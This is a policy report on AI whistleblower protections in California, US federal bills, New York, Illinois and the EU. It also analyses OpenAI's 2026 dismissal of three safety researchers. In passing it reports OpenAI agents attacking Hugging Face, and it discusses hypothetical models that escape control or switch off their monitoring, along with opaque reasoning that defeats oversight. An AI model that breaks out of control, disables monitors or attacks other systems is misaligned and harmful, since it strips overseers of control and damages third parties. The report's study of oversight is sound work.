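Small differences in expected harm can decide whether the law protects an employee. It counts deaths and serious injuries together and requires more than 50, so an accident with forty deaths and ten serious injuries would fall one short unless it also did more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI objects that nobody can estimate novel AI risks this precisely, and that employees who are unsure may say nothing. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the harm would pass the threshold, which leaves some room for error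 but does not help someone who expects only forty deaths.

The requirement for a single incident excludes some much larger harms. If a chatbot encouraged hundreds of people to kill themselves over several years, the deaths would not come from one incident. Wiener told the September hearing that such suicides "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill", but under the final text they almost certainly do not.

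Suppose the safety engineer reports the escaping model to the attorney general, hears nothing for two months, and gives her results to a newspaper reporter. The law bars the company from punishing her for the report to the attorney general, but it doesn't protect her disclosure to the reporter, even if the danger is imminent. The company can fire her for that disclosure and can probably sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

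The public may hear nothing from the attorney general either, because California exempts covered employees' reports from its public-records law. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. He must also publish a yearly summary without names, but the first is not due until January 2027, and until then outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has used the new protection.

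### The case for a narrow law

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the state should not rewrite whistleblower law for one industry. They wrote that existing law protected employees who reported illegal acts, a standard everyone could understand. The groups added that researchers often disagree about whether an experiment is dangerous, so a company could not easily tell when an employee's warning was legally protected.

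They were right that danger is harder to define than illegality, but wrong that existing law already dealt with the problem. They cited a state rule on unsafe working conditions, which is little use if the people in danger are outside the workplace, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which mainly protects people who report fraud against shareholders. Neither would clearly have protected an employee who reported that a lawful product could help someone make a biological weapon.

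Narrowing the law also didn't make clear whom it protects. It may be harder to decide whether a security engineer is a covered employee than whether that person is an employee. Legislators could have made the law clearer and broader by protecting all employees.

Gandhi, whose organisation sponsored the bill, gave a different reason for compromise. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that the labs had a legitimate interest in protecting their trade secrets. This is a better argument for controlling who receives a report than for limiting who may make one. SB 53 exempts only covered employees' reports from the public-records law, but legislators could have extended that exemption to a sales employee's letter to the attorney general. Wider protection would still add some risk of leaks, because more people would collect documents for reports,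 and the state would have to sort through more mistaken warnings.

LawAI sees one advantage in the restriction. People who manage these risks are usually the best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. But the same reasoning applies to the outside testers whom the law leaves out. The advantage also depends on safety staff being willing to speak, and they may have the most to lose.

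The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, cars and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover ordinary safety hazards. The comparison shows that protecting reports of unsafe practices that might be legal is workable and not new, though Wiener had said SB 53 was the first law he knew of to do so. Luskin points out that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law, also protects whistleblowers without setting a minimum amount of harm.

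The law's protection for reporting violations covers the whole staff and now applies to a lab's published safety promises, so Luskin goes too far in calling the law "all but unusable". That description may prove true of the protection for reporting dangers that aren't illegal, which requires an employee to meet several uncertain tests at once.

LawAI's most worrying criticism is that employees can report a danger that breaks no law, but the state may be unable to act on the report. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, and the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. Extending the law to cover everyone would not fix this. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, can use other laws, and his public-nuisance claim against OpenAI does not depend on a breach of SB 53, but he brought it four months after the attack on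 Hugging Face. A safety engineer would want him to act before the model escaped, and SB 53 gives him no new power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

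## What protection do other laws offer or propose?

A bill before Congress would protect sales employees and self-employed testers, whom California's SB 53 does not cover. Since August 2026, EU law has protected workers who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, including, in some cases, those who go to the press. New York's frontier AI law does not protect whistleblowers. Illinois's law, which takes effect in January 2027, mostly repeats California's.

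### What the federal bill covers

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two fellow Republicans and three Democrats. According to LawAI, the row over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade legislators that the law had gaps.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety. It would apply to anyone in business who pays them for work, not only to frontier developers. Because the bill also defines AI very broadly, a hospital technician who warned a regulator about diagnostic software could qualify.

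The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do little to protect outside evaluators. If a METR researcher found that a lab had misreported a test, the lab could still cut off her access, because her employer is METR. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

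The bill protects reports about two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. An example is the flaw William Saunders described to the Senate, which could have let engineers steal OpenAI's models. An employee who reported such a flaw would not have to name a law the company had broken or estimate how many deaths a theft could cause.

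An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so the engineer who expects a model to kill forty workers at a chemical plant could report the danger, and a tester who thinks criminals will use a model to shut down a power grid could too.

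Gitau and colleagues object to the bill's words about failing to respond, which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They say an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company's conduct was a violation. But the wording also creates a timing problem. Read literally, the bill might not protect an engineer who discovers that a model can switch off its monitoring and tells her manager the same day, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond to the danger.

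The first half of the definition also has a gap, because it covers only federal law, while the labs' main safety duties in the United States come from state law. If a company broke the safety plan it published under SB 53, that would not by itself be an AI violation. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, wanted the bill to cover a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols, and gave OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o as an example.

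The bill protects reports to a manager, a colleague with authority to act, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress, but not disclosures to journalists. SB 53 leaves open whether reports to Congress are protected. Gitau and colleagues would protect an employee who went public after other channels had failed, or because the danger was serious and imminent, a proposal similar to the fourth principle of the right-to-warn letter. Ganz and Koch, two of Gitau's three co-authors, have elsewhere advised against protecting public disclosures, citing a lack of American precedent.

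### What a whistleblower could win

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that whistleblowers would have six years to file a claim. In the bill's text, that limit applies to the lawsuit. Employees would first have to file a complaint, and for that step the bill borrows the procedures of a federal law on airline whistleblowers, which allows only 90 days. An employee who relied on the six-year figure might therefore miss the complaint deadline and lose the case.

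A whistleblower who won under the bill would get the job back with the same seniority, along with compensation, legal costs and double back pay with interest. The value of the back pay at a lab depends on whether it includes equity. Suppose an Anthropic engineer earning the median self-reported pay of $557,000 a year wins after two years out of work. Double back pay would be about $2.2 million if equity counts, but about $960,000 to $1.25 million if a court counts only cash. Gitau and colleagues cite a California ruling that stock options are not wages, and want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

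The bill doesn't mention cancelling vested equity either. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it is unclear whether a court would treat this as retaliation. A former employee would have a good argument that it is, because the bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment". The same words might also forbid a company from shutting a critic out of share sales.

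No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first. But a company could still write an intimidating contract and hope that nobody tested it. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the approach of the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes it an offence to impose such a contract. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements deter people who don't know the terms are unenforceable.

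The bill also has no fines. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue per violation, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They would also let foreign employees whose visas were at risk because of retaliation stay and work in the United States while their complaints were pending.

The table compares the bill with SB 53's rules on reporting a danger that breaks no law.

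| | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may report** | Covered employees of frontier developers | Current and former employees and contractors of almost any business |
| **On what** | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | A security lapse that exposes advanced AI to theft, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| **To whom** | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a suitable covered employee | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress, a manager or a suitable colleague |
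| **Remedy** | A lawsuit, with legal fees, a possible temporary order and probably damages | A Labor Department complaint, then a lawsuit; the job back, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

SB 53 is stronger in a few respects. It requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, and it lets an employee ask a judge for a temporary order at the start of a case. Under the airline procedures, the Labor Department can order a company to provisionally reinstate an employee only after investigating and finding reasonable cause.

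### Why Congress has not passed it

The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Grassley chairs a different committee, so he could not schedule a vote on it. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the health committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. A year later, the tracking site Legisletter still showed no action after the referral.

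Protecting AI whistleblowers has support in both parties. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu sponsored the House version of the bill, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that more than thirty senators from both parties belong to a caucus that supports whistleblowers. The labs have reportedly lobbied against laws containing such protections, but a bill can also stall because nobody who controls the legislative schedule makes it a priority.

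Grassley has tried to bypass the committee twice. In June 2026 he and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them.

In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in November, and it is unclear who stopped it or why. The reason may have had little to do with AI. Around that time, senators from both parties were blocking one another's bills on subjects from children's online safety to government fraud, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026).

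The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills lapse. Unless the protections survive in the defence bill, supporters will have to introduce a new bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. Grassley will lose his chairmanship, but half of the bill's original Senate sponsors were Democrats, so a new version should have support in the majority.

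### New York and Illinois

New York nearly protected more people than California does. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version of the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, had a section protecting employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers. Whistleblower Network News reports that an employee could have asked a court for a temporary order. Legislators later removed the section. Cooley attributes the removal to the 2026 amendments, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates it earlier. The law firm Davis Polk agrees that the final act has no whistleblower protections.

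New York's general whistleblower law, which applies to every industry, still covers lab employees. Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among states because its law protects some reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. But LawAI explains that Illinois also protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. A sales employee in Chicago could therefore be protected for reporting a model that escapes its developer's control, while a colleague in San Francisco with the same evidence might not be.

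Illinois now has a frontier AI law too, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which defines covered employees and catastrophic risk almost exactly as California's SB 53 does. Both laws require an anonymous internal reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois rules on internal reporting as an advance on California's. Covered employees in Illinois may also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

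For the rest of the staff, a change to the state's general whistleblower law matters more. It will protect employees who report in good faith that a company has violated the new act, according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. Employees will eventually have more violations to report than in California, because companies must disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours and undergo an independent audit every year. But the audits and the duty to follow a published safety plan begin only in 2028. An engineer who learns in 2027 that her company has skipped a promised test may find that the company has not broken the Illinois act.

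### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is a general law that protects people who report breaches of EU rules on a long list of subjects. Each member state implements it through its own statute. Article 87 of the AI Act applied the directive to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. Before then, a lab employee had protection only if the company's conduct also broke rules on another listed subject, such as product safety or data protection.

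The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers. A tester at an outside firm hired by a lab would therefore have a much better claim than under SB 53 or the federal bill.

European workers are protected when they report breaches of the law, but not when they report dangers alone. This resembles the old gap in California law, but the gap matters less in the EU. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it.

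If a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered some harm at work, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds for its action. California, by contrast, first requires the worker to show that the report contributed to the punishment.

Under the directive, a worker may go public after reporting to the authorities if they take no appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months. The worker may go public immediately with reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or have little prospect of success. The safety engineer in the earlier example reports an escaping model, hears nothing for two months and gives her results to a newspaper. A company in California could fire her for going to the newspaper, but if she worked in Dublin she could argue that the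 danger was imminent. If she waited another month and still heard nothing, she might not need to make that argument.

People can send reports about general-purpose models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The office opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised on the channel, describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specifically for AI. People can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous, and the office can send them questions and progress updates through an encrypted inbox. For about the first eight months, though, anonymity was often their only protection, because the directive did not yet cover the AI Act.

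The AI Office can act on information from anywhere, but EU law probably would not stop a California company from firing a California employee who supplied it.

### Could Congress remove the state protections?

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject at all. Lawyers call this pre-emption. A president can't pre-empt state law alone. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding money from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reply of Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, a fellow Republican, that "an executive order can't block states".

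Grassley's bill has no pre-emption clause, so employees could use it alongside California's protections. The threat to those protections comes from broader AI bills. A law that overrode SB 53 could hurt whistleblowers without mentioning them, because SB 53 helps most lab employees by creating safety duties whose breach they can report. If Congress cancelled those duties, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would probably survive, because it applies to every industry. But an engineer whose company had skipped a promised test would again struggle to identify a law the company had broken.

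A good federal replacement would solve that problem, because section 1102.5 covers breaches of federal law too. SB 53's separate protection for reports of danger would be more vulnerable, as it applies only to frontier developers. Unless Congress made its intention clear, a court would have to decide whether that protection regulated AI or employment.

The Great American AI Act would replace at least some of the state rules it blocked. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft in June 2026. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), it would bar state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report critical incidents and undergo audits twice a year. The draft also includes whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's stronger.

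The draft's sponsors have since split it into separate bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, contains the safety duties. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear what would happen to the whistleblower sections in the California and Illinois laws. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December, but while they are separate, Congress could pass the pre-emption without the whistleblower protections.

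Anthropic's draft bill became public in October 2026, after the company had circulated it privately in Congress. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, it would stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, and would undo most of the three states' frontier laws. He does not discuss whistleblowers, and it is unclear whether SB 53's protections for them would survive. Even if they did, the bill would remove most of the state safety duties that employees can now accuse a company of breaking. Anthropic promised to rewrite the pre-emption clause after heavy criticism. The changes Wiblin describes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but would not restore those duties.

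### One law for AI, or one for every industry?

A whistleblower law for AI workers would follow the industry-by-industry pattern that Luskin traces from nuclear workers in 1978 to airline workers in 2000 and Wall Street workers in 2010, so it seems easier to pass than a general law. It could also address pressures specific to the labs, such as their control over when staff may sell equity. LawAI argues that an engineer who reads news about such a law is more likely to come forward, even if an older law already covered them. Legislators could also direct whistleblowers' reports to an office equipped to protect model weights and trade secrets.

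Specialized whistleblower laws leave out people who fall just outside their terms. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress had to amend the law in 2010. SB 53 has more such limits, which an employee relying on Illinois's general law doesn't need to know.

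Companies can fairly object that a general law would expose more secrets, but limiting who may receive a report would reduce that risk. Courts have decades of experience with the "substantial and specific danger" standard and have not required federal employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

Legislators can pass both a general whistleblower law and one specific to AI. Illinois will have a general law that protects reports of danger and an AI law that creates duties whose breach workers can report. Grassley's bill is closer to a general statute than its title suggests, because it covers almost any business that uses AI. It is weakest on the issues that best justify a separate law for AI labs: equity, foreign workers' visas and the outside evaluators who test the models.

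## Did the protections work when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026?

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. Balesni and Korbak say the company blamed their dealings with outside safety researchers, which no American law clearly protects. California's SB 53 may have protected concerns the three raised inside OpenAI, but the law would help them only if those concerns contributed to their dismissals, and OpenAI denies that they did. None of the three appears to have sued.

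### What the three were working on

OpenAI's reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text partly shows how a model reached a decision, and OpenAI's staff used it to investigate their agents' attack on Hugging Face. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-written with Wang and others, which argued that companies should preserve this visibility. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might be more capable, but its developer would find it harder to see what the model was planning.

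In the summer of 2026 some lab employees were discussing such designs, and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's draft on OpenAI's internal Slack, in a channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

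Korbak knew Greenblatt through the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had let METR examine the incident and made Korbak its technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help analyse the logs. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access.

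### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

Security staff called in several employees and asked Balesni, Korbak and Wang to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said, according to Hindustan Times, that the staff suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

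OpenAI apparently suspected that the researchers had told Greenblatt about its model designs and that he had told the press. All four deny leaking to The Information, and OpenAI's public statements do not accuse any of them of it. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, so using them proves little. But using them also erased messages that might have cleared the researchers.

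The phone inspections could affect people who had nothing to do with the leak. If an employee had lawfully written to the attorney general from a personal phone, unlocking that phone for the company might expose the report.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

Korbak says OpenAI told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". In a post quoted by KJZZ, he said nobody had told him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He thought the company was implying that he had leaked intellectual property.

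Wang's case had no obvious connection with evaluators. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she wrote that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. The inbox remained mixed with her own in her phone's mail app. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake in September, told the executive immediately and did not share the contents.

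An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. That is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given, unless OpenAI objected to something she did with the email. The company has not publicly said that she did anything with it.

OpenAI says all three violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Signal was not an approved channel, but the company says using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. On 9 October OpenAI added that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described. It also said that it forgives good-faith mistakes, that it had championed the researchers' voices, and that it never dismisses employees for raising concerns.

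The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's case is difficult to assess because the company has not disclosed the main evidence. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons for keeping such evidence private. But the three researchers cannot rebut an accusation that OpenAI has not specified.

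The researchers' own explanation also has a weakness, because OpenAI had tolerated a lot of public criticism from them. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad he was allowed to say so. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. OpenAI also chose Korbak to work with METR. The three could reply that a company may tolerate general criticism much more easily than opposition to the design of its next models.

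### What neither side disputes

Korbak was OpenAI's contact for the METR investigation. He communicated with Greenblatt through the company's Slack and also on Signal, which OpenAI had not approved for this. Wang opened an email meant for an executive. OpenAI inspected the researchers' phones during a leak inquiry and then dismissed all three at the same time.

The dispute is over whether confidential information left the company and why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information in the investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was.

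### The letter of 8 October

The researchers addressed a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, and published it on 8 October. They made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping it.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models.
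- It should support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

They also asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This was their most practical request, because their defence depends partly on unwritten norms. They wrote that OpenAI had developed its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Korbak believed he was following them. Balesni had checked with his managers, and Engadget quotes the letter as saying the outside contacts took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". If the policies were as clear as OpenAI says, it could publish the relevant rule without revealing anything about a model.

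OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that the company would have said this even if it disagreed, since no company would announce that it opposed open discussion. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and Mowshowitz found no public comment from people still at OpenAI, who may be afraid or may not know what happened.

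### Would SB 53 protect them?

No court has applied SB 53 to the dismissals, and important facts remain private, so any answer is analysis and not a legal finding.

The three were probably covered employees. They all worked on safety teams. Balesni and Korbak also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, which makes it easier to argue that they were responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Public accounts are less clear about Wang's exact duties.

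It is less clear whether they raised a protected subject. The law's three kinds of catastrophic risk include a model evading its developer's control, which could happen more easily if the developer could not follow the model's reasoning. But the law requires a specific and substantial danger. A proposal that all companies should avoid certain designs might be too general. A warning that OpenAI could no longer monitor a particular model would have a stronger claim to protection, especially after its agents had broken into another company. Korbak's complaint about METR's access concerned oversight, and he would have to connect it to a danger on the required scale or to a violation of law.

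Outside evaluators such as Greenblatt, METR and Redwood are not permitted recipients of protected disclosures, because they are neither government authorities nor people inside OpenAI who could investigate or correct the problem. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably should not be one. Grassley's federal bill would not protect such disclosures either. OpenAI's invitation to METR might show that Korbak was doing his job, but it would not make his messages protected disclosures.

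The three also raised concerns inside the company, however, and the law treats those conversations differently.

| What they did | Protected subject? | Permitted recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak and Balesni communicated with Greenblatt | Uncertain | No |
| Balesni discussed opaque designs with an executive and a board member | Possibly | Probably |
| Balesni and Korbak criticised AI development or OpenAI on social media | Uncertain | No |

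An internal warning stays protected even if the employee later makes an unprotected disclosure. If the internal warnings qualified for protection and probably contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed the three researchers anyway. It would then have to explain the breach of trust to a judge or arbitrator, though perhaps not to the public.

The reasons Korbak and Balesni say they heard for their dismissal could hurt them in such a case. SB 53 does not protect talking to outside safety groups, so if OpenAI fired them for that, they would need evidence that it also acted because of what they had told its leaders.

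### Would the 2024 principles protect them?

The researchers say they lost their jobs after discussing risks with outsiders without revealing secrets. If so, OpenAI broke the right-to-warn letter's third principle, which called for a culture of open criticism. If OpenAI's account is right, it may not have broken the principle, which allows companies to protect trade secrets. A model's architecture is an obvious example of a trade secret.

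The first principle, against silencing critics, seems to have held up better. The three researchers published their letter about a week after leaving and have continued to criticise OpenAI. Under the exit agreements of early 2024, that could have cost them their vested equity.

The second principle would have given staff an anonymous way to reach an independent organisation with relevant expertise. METR has the expertise, but Korbak communicated with its investigator under his own name and on an app his employer had not approved. A formal channel would have made it much clearer what he could send and how.

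The fourth principle covers confidential information that an employee makes public after other processes have failed. The three researchers say they disclosed no confidential information. Balesni was also still discussing his proposal with OpenAI's leaders, so it would have been difficult to argue that the internal process had failed.

The case still shows a problem with excluding all trade secrets from protection, because the secret an employee needs to report may be a design that makes models harder to monitor. An evaluator could examine that design in confidence without giving it to competitors. Bullock has good reason to hesitate over protecting leaks to any private group that works on safety. The argument is stronger for protecting disclosures to an evaluator that the company has already given access, provided the evaluator has a duty to keep them secret.

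### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on its team for controlling superintelligence, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. According to Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner had also refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign.

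Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with outside researchers for comment, and that this was normal at OpenAI at the time. Balesni and Korbak make much the same defence. In both years OpenAI treated contact with outsiders as a breach of confidentiality, while the people it dismissed thought they were following normal practice.

If Aschenbrenner could prove his claim that OpenAI blamed his firing on his security memo to the board, he would have direct evidence that the company punished him for an internal report. The three researchers have not described anything as clear. SB 53 did not exist when Aschenbrenner was fired in 2024, and even under that law he would have to show that the weak security created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Grassley's bill would suit his case better because it covers security lapses.

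Wang said that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. Aschenbrenner's case gives her claim some support, but his account is also one-sided. Two disputed cases in two and a half years are not enough to show that OpenAI uses leak inquiries to remove critics.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Other OpenAI employees had raised concerns internally and apparently kept their jobs, but their warnings had little effect. Months before the July attack, two of them told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who were citing The New York Times.

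On 29 October OpenAI said it had run its new monitors on a replay of the attack and they had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who build a monitor after an attack have the advantage of knowing what it should look for. Even so, the replay supports the two employees' view that better monitoring could have made a difference.

Protection from retaliation would not have solved this problem, because it does not require executives to act on a warning. SB 53's anonymous channel might have helped a little, because OpenAI must share the channel's reports with its directors. It is unclear whether the two employees used the channel or whether any director heard about the warning before July.

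### Congress and the regulators

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had been questioning OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack since August. The company replied on 31 August without mentioning the employees' warnings. Casar's office called the reply insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released the logs he requested. When news of the dismissals broke, he said it looked as though the company was firing whistleblowers.

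On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on the company's most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

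The deadline was 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer. The signatories could not force it to answer because their party was in the minority. From January 2027, Democrats will control the House committees, which can issue subpoenas.

No official inquiry is known to focus on the dismissals. Nolan reports that in the same week, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation into AI safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. California's November lawsuit does not allege retaliation. One of the researchers might have complained to a regulator in confidence, and the public might not know.

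### What staff may now tell an evaluator

On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced its first agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models, would send people to work at OpenAI.

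The most detailed public rules on talking to staff concern Apollo, which is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI decides which employees the team may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to more people.

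Apollo is also limited in how it can use the answers. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it may publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

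Suppose an engineer knows that nobody ran a promised weapons test. If she is on the approved list and the test is within Apollo's remit, she can tell Apollo with much less fear of breaking a rule, and Apollo can look for the missing results itself. She would be in a better position than Korbak, who had to rely on his understanding of the company's norms. If she isn't on the list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before she can explain the problem, so she would lose the confidentiality that might have made her willing to speak.

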